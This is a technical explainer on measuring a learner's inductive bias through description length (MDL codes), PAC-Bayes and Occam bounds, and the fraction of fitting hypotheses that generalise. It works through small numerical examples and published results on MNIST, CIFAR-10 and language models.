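# Measuring inductive bias: description length, PAC-Bayes bounds and the fraction of fitting hypotheses that generalise

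## Inductive bias and what has to be fixed before it can be measured

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some hypotheses over others that fit its training data equally well. A hypothesis is a rule that assigns a label to every possible input, such as a line through a cloud of points, a decision tree, or a neural network with particular weights. A machine learning algorithm picks a rule using a finite set of examples, and people then apply that rule to other inputs. Many rules agree on the examples and disagree elsewhere, so something other than the examples has to determine which one the algorithm picks. This may be the design of the model, the training algorithm, an explicit penalty on complicated rules, or an engineer's knowledge of the problem.

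Researchers have tried to measure this preference since the 1980s. We consider three kinds of measure. The first is the length, in bits, of a message that transmits the training labels using a model. The second is the complexity term in a PAC-Bayes bound, a guarantee, computed from training data, on how often a learned rule will err on new inputs ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"). The third is the fraction of rules fitting the training data that also work well on new inputs.

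### Three points and too many functions

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example small enough that the candidate functions can be counted. A learner must recover a function that maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. Arithmetic is modulo 19, so 18 + 1 = 0. The learner sees that 4 maps to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must predict what 0 maps to.

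Most people would say 0, on the guess that the function is f₁(x) = x. But f₂(x) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 passes through the same three points and sends 0 to 9. Altogether 19¹⁶ functions, about 288 quintillion, agree with the observations, and exactly one nineteenth of them send 0 to any particular value. A learner that starts with equal belief in every function, and strikes out those that the observations refute, therefore knows no more about 0 than it did at the outset. Fifteen further observations would not change this for the one input still unseen. (The result belongs to a family known as the no-free-lunch theorems.)

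Restricting the candidates to polynomials of degree three or less leaves 19⁴ = 130,321, of which 19 fit the data. Each of the 19 is x plus a constant multiple of (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11). One is f₁, and the other 18 disagree with f₁ on every unseen input, because that product is never zero there. Among the 361 straight lines, only f₁ fits, so if f₁ is the true function, a learner restricted to lines predicts every input correctly after three examples.

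Ebtekar and colleagues then build a rival class, the cubics that begin x³ − 4x². It also has 361 members, of which only f₂ fits the data. If the truth is f₂, this class succeeds and the lines fail. A reader may object that they rigged the rival class by copying its leading terms from f₂ after seeing the data. They admit this, but reply that the two cases are formally symmetric without a prior preference for f₁. The objection still gives a reason to choose the candidates before looking at the labels, a rule that all three measures depend on in some form. That rule excludes the rigged class, but it doesn't justify choosing lines.

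### Hypotheses, errors, priors and posteriors

The hypothesis space is the set of all functions under consideration. In the example, it might be all 19¹⁹ functions, the cubics or the lines. It is usually broader than the model class, which is the set of functions that one architecture can express. In *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023) want the hypothesis space to include every model class that someone might reasonably try, because they use it to describe a task rather than any model trained on it. The true function, also called the target or teacher, generates the correct labels.

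Training error is the fraction of training examples that a hypothesis gets wrong. Test error is the probability that it gets a fresh example wrong. Computing test error exactly requires knowing the distribution of examples, so practitioners estimate it on held-out labelled examples. Standard theory assumes that training and fresh examples come independently from the same distribution, so low test error doesn't guarantee that a hypothesis will work on a different one. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that can learn to copy an intermediate value because that value happens to equal the final answer on the training problems. This copying rule has low test error on more problems of the same kind but fails on different problems.

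A hypothesis with zero training error interpolates the data. Neural networks often interpolate and still do well on new inputs, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) discusses. When every candidate has zero training error, training error cannot distinguish hypotheses that generalise from those that don't, so the choice depends entirely on the learner's inductive bias.

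A prior is a probability distribution over hypotheses, fixed before anyone sees the training labels. A posterior is a distribution over hypotheses chosen afterwards. Bayes's rule gives one posterior by multiplying each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability that hypothesis assigns to the data, then rescaling so that the total is one. When the labels contain no noise, this removes every hypothesis that does not fit all the training labels and rescales the rest. PAC-Bayes theory also allows the posterior to be any other distribution that depends on the data, however the learner arrived at it (Alquier, 2021, *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*).

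A prior can express both usual forms of inductive bias. Sterkenburg and colleagues, following Mitchell's textbook, distinguish a restriction bias, which excludes some hypotheses, from a preference bias, which ranks those that remain. A prior excludes hypotheses by assigning them probability zero and ranks the rest by assigning them unequal probabilities.

### Why a code is a prior

Suppose a sender wants to name one hypothesis to a receiver as a string of 0s and 1s. The two agree beforehand on a codeword for each hypothesis, and they make sure that no codeword is the beginning of another, so that the receiver always knows where a codeword stops. This is a prefix code. Writing L(h) for the number of bits in the codeword for h, the lengths in any prefix code obey the Kraft inequality:

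Σₕ 2^(−L(h)) ≤ 1

*Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) proves the Kraft inequality with intervals. The numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary expansion starts with a given codeword of length L form an interval of length 2^(−L). Since no codeword begins another, these intervals do not overlap, so their lengths add up to at most 1. Conversely, given any list of codeword lengths that satisfies the inequality, one can choose disjoint intervals of the corresponding sizes and read a codeword from each.

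The inequality means that the quantities 2^(−L(h)) behave like probabilities. Every code therefore defines a prior (possibly one whose total falls short of 1), and every prior P defines a code with lengths −log₂ P(h), rounded up. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, drops the rounding, which changes the length of the whole message by at most one bit, and treats code lengths and probabilities as the same objects. He warns that using a code does not commit anyone to believing that the data come from the corresponding distribution.

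In the modulo-19 example, a code that treats all cubics alike uses log₂ 130,321, or about 17 bits, for each of them, and a code that treats all lines alike uses 8.5. A third code combines the two, with an opening bit that marks the function as "line" or "cubic". It takes 9.5 bits to name f₁ as a line and 18 to name f₂, so it gives f₁ 361 times the prior probability of f₂, which is a preference for simple functions in the ordinary sense. But if the opening bit marked "rival cubic" in place of "line", f₂ would have the shorter description. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that any prior can be described as a preference for simplicity, given a suitable choice of language.

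Here too, a short code length is informative only if the code was fixed before the data were seen. Grünwald points out that once a sequence is known, someone can always design a code that transmits it as the single digit 1. If the code is fixed in advance, at most a fraction 2^(−k) of all binary sequences of a given length can be shortened by more than k bits, so a sequence of fair coin tosses has less than one chance in a million of being shortened by more than 20 bits.

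Codes also give Bayes's rule a second reading. Vitányi and Li (2000), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, take minus the logarithm of both sides:

−log P(h | D) = −log P(h) − log P(D | h) + log P(D)

The last term is the same for every h, so the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability is the one that minimises the bits needed to encode h plus the bits needed to encode the data D for a receiver who already has h.

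An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it in a general-purpose programming language. Switching to another such language changes this length by at most a constant, though the constant may be large relative to a small data set. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so practical work uses weaker codes.

Two more conventions are needed. Logarithms to base 2 give bits and natural logarithms give nats, and one bit is ln 2, or about 0.693, nats. Work on coding mostly uses bits, work on PAC-Bayes mostly nats. And where the learner ends with a distribution Q and not a single hypothesis, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far Q has moved from the prior P:

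KL(Q‖P) = Σₕ Q(h) log [Q(h) / P(h)]

The divergence is zero when the two distributions coincide and infinite if Q puts weight on anything that has zero probability under P. Under a uniform prior over the cubics, a posterior that puts all its weight on f₁ has a divergence of 17 bits (11.8 nats), exactly the code length of f₁. A posterior spread evenly over all 19 cubics that fit has a divergence of 12.7 bits, which is lower because it narrows the prior less.

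### From Mitchell to Haussler

The term entered machine learning with Tom Mitchell's 1980 report *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. Mitchell defined a bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples (quoted in Gordon and desJardins, 1995, *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*). He argued that a program without a bias can never classify anything beyond the examples it has already seen. At the time, bias was largely determined by the language in which a program could express its concepts. In *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) addressed the risk that a program may be unable to learn the right concept because its language cannot express it, and proposed that programs extend their own languages.

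Haussler (1986), *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning*, put a figure on bias, which the work above did not do. Haussler (1988), *Quantifying Inductive Bias*, is the journal article that followed. The measure is based on the growth function, which is the largest number of different ways the hypotheses in a space can label m inputs as positive or negative, over all choices of m inputs. If this number equals 2^m, some set of m inputs can receive every possible labelling, and the space "shatters" that set. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the largest m for which this happens. For example, intervals on a line have a VC dimension of 2 because they can shatter two points but not three. With three points, they can produce seven of the eight labellings, but not the one where the outer points are positive and the middle one is negative.

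Haussler applied this to the hypotheses an algorithm might actually return, which can be far fewer than those its language can express. The concepts were conjunctions such as "red, and between 5 and 12 in size", over n attributes. An algorithm that returns the most specific conjunction consistent with the examples has an effective space of dimension up to 2n, and the number of examples in its guarantee grows at least in proportion to n. Suppose instead that the algorithm returns the conjunction with the fewest terms, and that the target has p terms. Then the effective space contains only conjunctions of at most p terms, and the number of examples grows with the logarithm of n. The language is the same in both cases, and a preference for short conjunctions accounts for the saving. (Finding the shortest one is NP-hard, so Haussler used a greedy approximation that gives up a little of it.)

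These guarantees hold for every target in the class and every distribution of examples, so the VC dimension cannot measure bias towards a particular target. The lines and the rival cubics have the same size, so any measure of size gives them the same score, although only one of the two classes contains f₁. Gordon and desJardins call a bias strong if it leaves a small space of hypotheses, and correct if that space contains the target. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe the same division in the mathematics. Capacity limits the gap between training and test error, but the error of the best hypothesis in the class depends on what one knows about the domain, and the analysis of that part is informal. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) remarks that the ideal bias would be a space containing only the right answer, but finding that space is the same problem as the original learning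 problem.

A less constrained model can supply more useful bias than a more constrained one. Boopathy and colleagues found that certain vision transformers beat convolutional networks on the image benchmark ImageNet, although transformers are arguably less constrained. By their reckoning, the transformers supply more of the bias that this task needs.

Later theory took the prior into account. Haussler, Kearns and Schapire (1994), in *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning*, studied average-case learning, where how quickly a learner improves depends on the prior over concepts. In 2019 François Chollet proposed counting the information a system needs beyond its training data, and Boopathy and colleagues gave that idea a probabilistic definition.

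### What a measurer has to specify

Six things must be fixed before inductive bias can be measured: the hypothesis space, the prior, the learner, the data, the target and the error level. Not every measure needs all six, but leaving out one that it does need can change the answer drastically. If the truth in the modulo-19 example is f₁, the share of functions fitting the three points that also get every unseen input right depends on the hypothesis space. The share is one in 19¹⁶ (68 bits) among all functions, one in 19 (4.2 bits) among the cubics, 100% (0 bits) among the lines, and zero (infinitely many bits) among the rival cubics. The error level matters nearly as much. Allowing mistakes on up to half of the 16 unseen inputs reduces the 68 bits to about 21.

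The learner belongs on the list because two procedures can search the same space and return different hypotheses. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) shows this with polynomial regression. Gradient descent finds the smallest-norm coefficient vector that solves the least-squares problem. With Legendre polynomials in their standard form, a degree-10 component needs a coefficient ten times as large as a constant component of the same size does, so gradient descent fits what it can with low degrees first. Rescaling the polynomials changes this preference without changing the set of functions they can express.

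The three measures quantify different things. Description length is the fewest bits needed to transmit the training labels, including the bits that describe the model. A PAC-Bayes bound uses the training data to put an upper limit on the test error of hypotheses drawn from the learner's posterior, with a small, stated chance that the limit fails. The specification measure, which Boopathy and colleagues call inductive bias complexity, is minus the log of the fraction of interpolating hypotheses whose test error is below a chosen level. It measures how much the learner's bias must contribute beyond what the training data provide.

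| To be fixed | Description length | PAC-Bayes bound | Specification measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis space | Whatever the code can express | Yes | Yes |
| Prior | Yes, in the form of a code | Yes, before the labels are seen | Yes; uniform in Boopathy and colleagues |
| Learner | Part of the code if the code retrains a model as labels arrive; otherwise only a means of finding a short description | Yes, it supplies the posterior | No |
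| Data | The training set | A training set drawn independently from one distribution | The training set that hypotheses must fit |
| Target | No | No | Yes, or a test set standing in for it |
| Error level | No | No, the bound returns one | Yes |

All three measures give a single number. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) objects to scalar measures because one number cannot help anyone decide between competing explanations of how the bias arises. The row for the target shows a different limit. Someone with only a labelled training set can compute a code length or a PAC-Bayes bound. The specification measure needs the true function, or a test set standing in for it, so it can grade the difficulty of a benchmark with known answers but cannot certify a model on a problem where the answers are unknown.

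## Measuring the description length of a model and its data

Suppose that Alice and Bob both have the inputs of a training set, such as 50,000 photographs, but only Alice has the labels. The description length of the labels is the number of bits Alice must send so that Bob can reconstruct them exactly. With K possible labels and n examples, a uniform code needs n log₂ K bits, whatever the labels are. If Alice has a model that gives probability p(yᵢ | xᵢ) to the correct label of input xᵢ, a code matched to those probabilities needs only

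−Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

bits. This sum is the cross-entropy loss that engineers minimise when they train a classifier. But Bob doesn't have Alice's model, so an honest count must also include the cost of getting it to him.

Jorma Rissanen built a theory of inference on this count in 1978. Under his minimum description length (MDL) principle, the best explanation is the one that makes the whole message shortest. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) lists Wallace and Boulton's "minimum message length" of 1968 among its precursors. Vitányi and Li trace Rissanen's inspiration to Ray Solomonoff, who had proposed predicting sequences from the shortest programs that print them.

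### Two-part, mixture and normalised maximum likelihood codes

Rissanen's first code has two parts. Alice names a hypothesis h, then sends the labels with its help:

L(y) = L(h) − Σᵢ log₂ p_h(yᵢ | xᵢ)

She picks the h that minimises the total. In the modulo-19 example, sending the three labels outright takes 3 log₂ 19 = 12.7 bits. Naming the line f₁ takes 8.5 bits, after which the labels need no more bits, so the line compresses the data. Naming a cubic takes 17 bits, which is more than sending the labels outright.

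When a hypothesis has real-valued parameters, Alice also has to decide how finely to round them. Coarse rounding worsens the fit, which lengthens the second part of the message, while fine rounding lengthens the first. The code has to use more bits for more precise parameters, because otherwise a network could store an entire corpus in the digits of a single weight, as *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) points out.

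Alice and Bob also need a code for hypotheses, which they can choose as freely as they would choose a prior. According to Grünwald, Rissanen at first chose the code with the shortest worst-case total length, which required a cumbersome division of the hypothesis space into discrete points. From 1984 he moved to one-part codes, in which Alice never names a hypothesis.

One of these is the Bayesian mixture code. Alice and Bob agree on a prior P and average the predictions of all hypotheses:

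L(y) = −log₂ Σₕ P(h) p_h(y)

Here p_h(y) is the probability h gives the whole list of labels. For continuous parameters, an integral replaces the sum. The mixture code is never longer than a two-part code with the same prior, because it sums the contributions of every hypothesis that fits, while the two-part code uses only the best one. The mixture can also predict better. In an example from Vitányi and Li, a coin lands heads with probability 1/3 or 2/3, and the evidence favours 1/3 by two to one. The best single hypothesis gives heads a probability of 1/3, but averaging over both gives the right prediction, 4/9.

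The user has to supply the prior, and a prior that puts little weight on the hypotheses that fit will lengthen the code. A uniform prior over the cubics gives the three labels in the modulo-19 example a length of 12.7 bits, the same as sending them outright. Cubics can pass through any three points, so this mixture gives every labelling the same probability and saves no bits.

The normalised maximum likelihood (NML) code replaces the prior with a worst-case criterion. It relies on the idea of regret, which is the number of extra bits a code needs beyond those needed by the best-fitting model known in hindsight:

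R(y) = L(y) − min_θ [−log₂ p_θ(y)]

where θ stands for the model's parameters. The NML code makes the largest possible regret as small as it can be. It gives each labelling the probability

p_NML(y) = max_θ p_θ(y) / Σ_y′ max_θ p_θ(y′)

where the sum runs over every labelling y′ that could have occurred. The regret is the logarithm of the denominator, and it is the same for all labellings. So a model class gets a short code only if it fits the actual labels well and fits many other labellings badly, as *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* (2023) notes.

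If a neural network can fit all Kⁿ labellings perfectly, every term in the sum is 1, the regret is n log₂ K, and the NML code is no better than the uniform code. One remedy is to multiply each p_θ by a weight that favours some parameters over others. Grünwald and Roos call this weight a luckiness function because it determines which data get a short code, and the user is lucky if such data turn up. Choosing it resembles choosing a prior, though the weights need not sum to one or express a belief.

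The best code therefore depends on the criterion. The strict form of minimum message length minimises the average length of a two-part code under a prior, and NML minimises the worst-case regret. *Entropic Strict Minimum Message Length and Its Connections to PAC-Bayes and NML* (Makalic and Schmidt, 2026) connects the two through a family of criteria with one adjustable parameter. For well-behaved models with d parameters, the choice of code matters less as data accumulate. Grünwald and Roos show that with sensible settings all these codes have a regret of about (d/2) log₂ n bits plus a constant.

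### Variational codes and the bits-back argument

The mixture code for a neural network requires an integral over perhaps millions of weights, which nobody can compute exactly. The variational code gives an upper limit on it. Alice and Bob agree on a prior P over the weights, and Alice chooses a distribution Q, usually an independent bell curve for each weight. The length is

L(y) = KL(Q‖P) + E_{θ∼Q} [−Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

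The expectation is the average cost of the labels when θ comes from Q. The KL term, in bits, pays for the weights. It may look too small, since naming precise weights from the prior takes −log₂ P(θ) bits, which grows without limit as the rounding gets finer. The bits-back argument, which goes back to Hinton and van Camp in 1993, explains the discount:

1. Alice has some unrelated message to send as well. She uses part of it, in place of coin tosses, to draw θ from Q. This uses up −log₂ Q(θ) bits of that message.
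2. She sends θ with the code that matches the prior, at a cost of −log₂ P(θ) bits, and then sends the labels using θ.
3. Bob decodes θ and the labels. He now has everything Alice had when she computed Q, so he computes Q too and works out which bits led her to draw θ. He has received that part of the unrelated message for free.

Sending the weights takes a net log₂ [Q(θ)/P(θ)] bits, which averages to KL(Q‖P). Finer rounding adds the same amount to −log₂ P(θ) and −log₂ Q(θ), so it cancels. The width of Q now determines how precisely each weight is specified, so with a broad prior, a weight that Alice can leave vague needs few bits.

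*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) observes that this length is minus the evidence lower bound, the standard objective of variational inference, so any variational inference method also yields a code length. It exceeds the length of the mixture code by exactly KL(Q‖Bayes posterior) bits, so a poor choice of Q makes the code longer. The choice of prior remains a problem, which *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) calls "seemingly arbitrary". It uses codes whose prior can itself adapt, and proves that an asymptotically optimal family exists for transformer encoders. This asymptotic result doesn't single out a prior for a particular finite data set.

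### Prequential codes

A prequential code (short for "predictive sequential") avoids describing the weights. Alice and Bob agree on an architecture, initial weights, a training procedure and the seed for any random numbers. Alice sends the first few labels with a uniform code. Both of them train a network on those labels, and Alice sends the next block using that network's predictions. They retrain on everything sent so far and carry on:

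L(y) = t₁ log₂ K − Σₛ Σ_{i in block s} log₂ p_{θₛ}(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here t₁ is the number of labels sent at the start with a uniform code, and θₛ are the weights after training on all data before block s. Bob ends up with the labels and can train the same final network as Alice. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) therefore describes the method as a joint encoding of the data and the final model.

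The code now includes the training procedure and the order and block size of the data. *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining* (2020) states that order does not affect the total for simple predictors that only count past outcomes. Reordering the examples does change a network's total, because it changes the network's intermediate predictions. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) recommends using one order for all comparisons or averaging over several. Large blocks save computing time, but Alice then sends many labels using an outdated network.

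Overconfident predictions can make the code very long. If the first seven labels are all 0 and the learner predicts by raw frequency, it assigns probability zero to a 1, so encoding the first 1 takes infinitely many bits. Smoothing the estimate slightly prevents this. Even so, in *Asymptotic Log-loss of Prequential Maximum Likelihood Codes*, Grünwald and de Rooij found that these codes can do either better or worse than mixture and NML codes when the data come from outside the model family.

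### Ten ones in a hundred labels

A small example shows what each choice costs. Alice has 100 binary labels, of which 10 are ones, and the inputs carry no information. Her model says that each label is 1 with probability θ. The best value in hindsight is 0.1, which gives

10 log₂ 10 + 90 log₂ (10/9) = 46.9 bits.

Alice can't achieve this, because Bob doesn't know in advance that θ is 0.1. Laplace's rule estimates θ from the labels as they arrive. After m labels, of which m₁ were ones, it gives the next label a probability of (m₁ + 1)/(m + 2) of being 1. Multiplying the probabilities it gives to the 100 actual labels yields 1/(101 × C(100, 10)), whatever order the labels come in, where C(100, 10) is the number of ways to place 10 ones among 100 positions. The code length is therefore log₂ 101 + log₂ C(100, 10) ≈ 6.7 + 44.0 ≈ 50.6 bits. The mixture code with a uniform prior over θ has the same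 length.

The regret is 3.7 bits, the price of not knowing θ beforehand. For NML, the denominator is a sum over the possible numbers of ones:

Σₖ C(100, k) (k/100)^k (1 − k/100)^(100−k) ≈ 13.2

Its logarithm is also 3.7 bits. The two values are close because the data contain 10 ones. Laplace's rule has a regret of 3.0 bits with 50 ones and 6.7 bits with none, while the NML regret stays at 3.7 bits. The approximation (d/2) log₂ n gives 3.3 bits before the constant is added.

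| Code | Choice | Bits | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part | θ from 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95 | 51.8 | 4.9 |
| Two-part | θ from 0.00, 0.01, …, 1.00 | 53.6 | 6.7 |
| Two-part | θ as a 64-bit number | 110.9 | 64.0 |
| Mixture | Uniform prior | 50.6 | 3.7 |
| Mixture | 99.9% of the prior on θ = 0.5, the rest uniform | 60.6 | 13.7 |
| Variational | Uniform prior, Q left equal to the prior | 144.3 | 97.4 |
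| Prequential | Uniform for 50 labels, then one estimate by Laplace's rule (5 ones in each half) | 73.5 | 26.6 |

Excess precision or a bad Q can make a code longer than the 100 bits of the uniform code. The two-part code with 101 values of θ also wastes bits. Once Bob hears "0.10", he can infer that exactly 10 labels are ones, since Alice would otherwise have chosen a different value. The second part of the message still reserves codewords for other numbers of ones, which makes the message 2.9 bits longer than it would be with Laplace's rule.

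Laplace's rule doesn't use the inputs, yet it saves 49 bits compared with the uniform code. When some labels are much more common than others, the fair comparison is therefore with a code that uses only their frequencies.

### Code lengths on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Large networks once seemed to violate the MDL principle, because their weights take far more bits to write down than the labels do. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, tested this on two image benchmarks, each with ten balanced classes. MNIST has 60,000 handwritten digits for training, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small photographs.

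| Code | MNIST, kilobits | Test accuracy | CIFAR-10, kilobits | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Two-part, compressed network | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Variational | 24.1 | 95.5% | 89.0 | 61.6% |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |
| Prequential with switching | 4.05 | 99.5% | 34.6 | 93.3% |

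(One table in the paper lists the variational MNIST result as 22.2 kilobits with 98.2% accuracy; the text and another table agree on the figures above.)

The prequential code showed that large networks do compress the labels. Surprisingly, the variational code needed six times as many bits as the prequential code on MNIST and twice as many on CIFAR-10, even though its training objective is the code length itself. Blier and Ollivier suggested that the optimisation had failed to find the best Q, that independent bell curves approximate the true posterior poorly, or that even the exact mixture code is long for these networks. They doubted that the prior was the cause, because they had tried several, and left the problem open.

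The variational and prequential results differ in the learner as well as the code. The best variational results came from small networks, while the best prequential results came from deep convolutional networks trained with dropout and, on CIFAR-10, data augmentation. Augmentation alters training images in ways that shouldn't change their labels, such as mirroring them. It adds information about photographs that Alice and Bob share from the start, and the code length doesn't include that information.

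Prequential codes also have a weakness, the catch-up phenomenon. On CIFAR-10, the best network encoded new labels in fewer bits than the uniform code after about 1,000 examples, but its poor early predictions kept its total code length above the uniform code's until about 5,000. With switching, Alice uses the best model for each block and tells Bob which one it is. Switching between stopping times of a single network gave a code length of 34.9 kilobits, almost as short as switching between architectures.

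Blier and Ollivier also trained on MNIST images with random labels. Ordinary training can fit these labels perfectly, but they can hardly be compressed. The variational code length settled at the length of a uniform code, with nothing stored in the weights. With the true labels, the code length fell well below that level, and the KL term made up about half of it. Code length can therefore distinguish learning from memorisation even when training error is zero in both cases.

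### Excess description length

A prequential code length includes bits due to the learner's initial ignorance and bits due to label noise that no amount of training would remove. Isolating the first part requires subtracting the second, which can be estimated in several ways. Regret subtracts the code length of the training labels under the final network. For an interpolating network this is close to zero, so almost the whole prequential code length counts as regret, even if the labels were random. Surplus description length, which Whitney and colleagues introduced in 2021, subtracts n times the lowest expected loss the model class can achieve, which is usually unknown.

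Donoway and colleagues subtract n times the test loss of the final network:

EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n L_test(θ*)

Here ℓ is the number of bits needed to encode label i using the network trained on the labels before it, and θ* denotes the final weights. Excess description length (EDL) is the area between the learning curve and its final level. Suppose two learners each see 1,000 examples and stay at 1 bit per label until they drop to 0.1, one after 100 examples and the other after 500. Their EDLs are 90 and 450 bits. They predict equally well in the end, but the faster learner needed less information from the data because its bias already suited the task.

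When examples are independent draws from one distribution, the expected EDL is n times the gap between the average expected loss during the first pass and the final expected loss. It can't be negative if no training step, on average, raises the loss on new examples. Training far into overfitting breaks that condition. Donoway and colleagues derive an expected EDL of zero for random labels, assuming the final test loss stays at the level of guessing. A network that memorises random labels and becomes overconfident would have a higher test loss, which could push the EDL below zero.

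EDL is meant to show whether fine-tuning a language model draws out an ability it already has or teaches it a new one. In companion experiments on models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, EDL per token fell steadily with more data when the model already had the ability, but rose at first when it did not. Teaching a model a skill such as multiplication in advance reduced the information thresholds on a later task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, as expected if the earlier training had changed the model's bias. EDL depends on the training algorithm, so comparisons between models or tasks should use the same one. Measuring EDL also requires test data.

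### Description length when many weights give the same function

The approximation (d/2) log₂ n assumes that different parameters always give different predictions. Neural networks violate this assumption because many settings of the weights can produce the same function. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) derives a two-part code for this case using singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for such models.

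Alice sends Bob the name of a prediction rule instead of a set of weights. They choose a finite grid of rules so that every rule the network can express lies within a small divergence ε of some grid point. The codeword for a grid point has length log₂ [Vol(W)/V(ε)], where Vol(W) is the volume of all weight settings and V(ε) is the volume of those that give nearly the same predictions as the grid point. Rules that take up more of the weight space therefore get shorter codewords.

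As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly like ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. The best grid has ε proportional to 1/n, because n examples can't support finer distinctions. Compared with a code that uses the true distribution, the excess length is

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

where m is a whole number describing the geometry of the best solutions. Take a model with two weights whose excess loss is w₁² + w₂². The settings with excess loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1, or d/2. If w₂ has no effect, the excess loss is w₁² alone, and the settings form a strip of width 2√ε, so λ = 1/2. With a million examples, the leading term is 19.9 bits in the first model and 10.0 in the second.

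Urdshals and colleagues tested the idea on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the weights to a grid and found the smallest number of grid values that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5. They then compared this number with an estimate of λ near the trained weights. The relation was nearly linear across many training checkpoints (R² = 0.98), though they left some checkpoints out of the fits. The theory predicts that λ is linearly related to the number of bits per weight, which is the logarithm of the number of grid values, so the fit supports a close association more than the exact formula. The theorem also assumes that the model can express the true distribution exactly, and nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer.

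### What a short code reveals about a learner

Every code defines a probability distribution, so a prequential code length measures the probability the learner gave the actual labels. Blier and Ollivier's best network gave the MNIST labels about 2^195,000 times the probability that uniform guessing gives them. Probabilities over all labellings add up to one, so the network must have given most other labellings far less. After each block, many functions fit the labels sent so far, and the code length of the next block shows whether the learner favours the functions that predict its labels correctly. In the modulo-19 example with f₁ as the true function, a learner that gives every function equal probability needs 80.7 bits to send all 19 labels. Restricting it to cubics reduces this to 17 bits, and restricting it to lines reduces it to 8.5. A learner restricted to the rival cubics eventually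 gives zero probability to a label that occurs, which makes its code length infinite.

A prequential length measures the combined bias of the architecture, the optimiser and everything else in the training procedure. The volume-based code of Urdshals and colleagues reflects only the preference built into the weight space. Neither directly measures test error. A classifier that gives the correct one of two labels a probability of 0.51 every time makes no mistakes but still needs 0.97 bits per label. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, switching shortened the code by almost a quarter while test accuracy stayed at 93.3%, because the savings came from labels sent early, using networks that would not be deployed.

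A code length also describes one particular list of labels, however they were generated. Drawing conclusions about new examples requires assuming some connection between them and the old ones, and allowing for the chance that the training set was unrepresentative. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) do this for prequential regret in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, and PAC-Bayes bounds do it for KL(Q‖P), which is also the code length of the weights in a variational code.

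## Deriving and computing a PAC-Bayes bound

A PAC-Bayes bound builds on a simpler guarantee, for a hypothesis h that someone picks before seeing any data. Write ê(h) for its training error on n independent examples and e(h) for its test error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives

Pr[ e(h) ≥ ê(h) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) ] ≤ δ

A learner picks its hypothesis after seeing the data. Among many hypotheses, some will by chance have lower error on the training set than on new data, and a learner that looks for low training error tends to pick them.

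### The Occam bound

The remedy is to allow each hypothesis a smaller probability of failure. The textbook *Machine Learning* (2025) describes δ as a confidence budget that the analyst divides among the hypotheses. If h has a codeword of L(h) bits, it can receive the share 2^(−L(h))δ. By the Kraft inequality, the shares add up to at most δ. The probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis satisfies

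e(h) ≤ ê(h) + √( [L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)] / 2n )

Hoeffding's inequality requires each share to be independent of the sample, which is why the code has to come first.

*Machine Learning* applies this to binary decision trees. It counts 2^(2^d) trees of depth d, one for each way of labelling the 2^d leaves, and its prior corresponds to a code that uses 2^d + d + 1 bits for each tree. A tree of depth 3 takes 12 bits, so with 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, its test error exceeds its training error by at most 0.075. A tree of depth 8 takes 265 bits, and the bound on the gap rises to 0.306. The deeper tree has the better guarantee only if its training error is lower by more than 23 percentage points.

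Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005) gets tighter bounds by replacing Hoeffding's inequality with the exact binomial distribution. With no training errors, the exact bound is 1 − (2^(−L(h))δ)^(1/n). If the three inputs in the modulo-19 example were independent uniform draws, the code for lines would give f₁ a bound of 0.948. This bound is vacuous, meaning no better than the error rate of random guessing (18/19, or 0.947), even though f₁ is right everywhere. The bound first falls below one half at 13 examples.

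The hypothesis with the best Occam bound need not have the shortest two-part code, because the bound and the code weigh L(h) against training error differently. Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, recall a 2004 result of Grünwald and Langford that, in the worst case, a learner that minimises the ordinary two-part code does not approach the lowest achievable error even with unlimited data. This suggests that the code penalises complexity too little.

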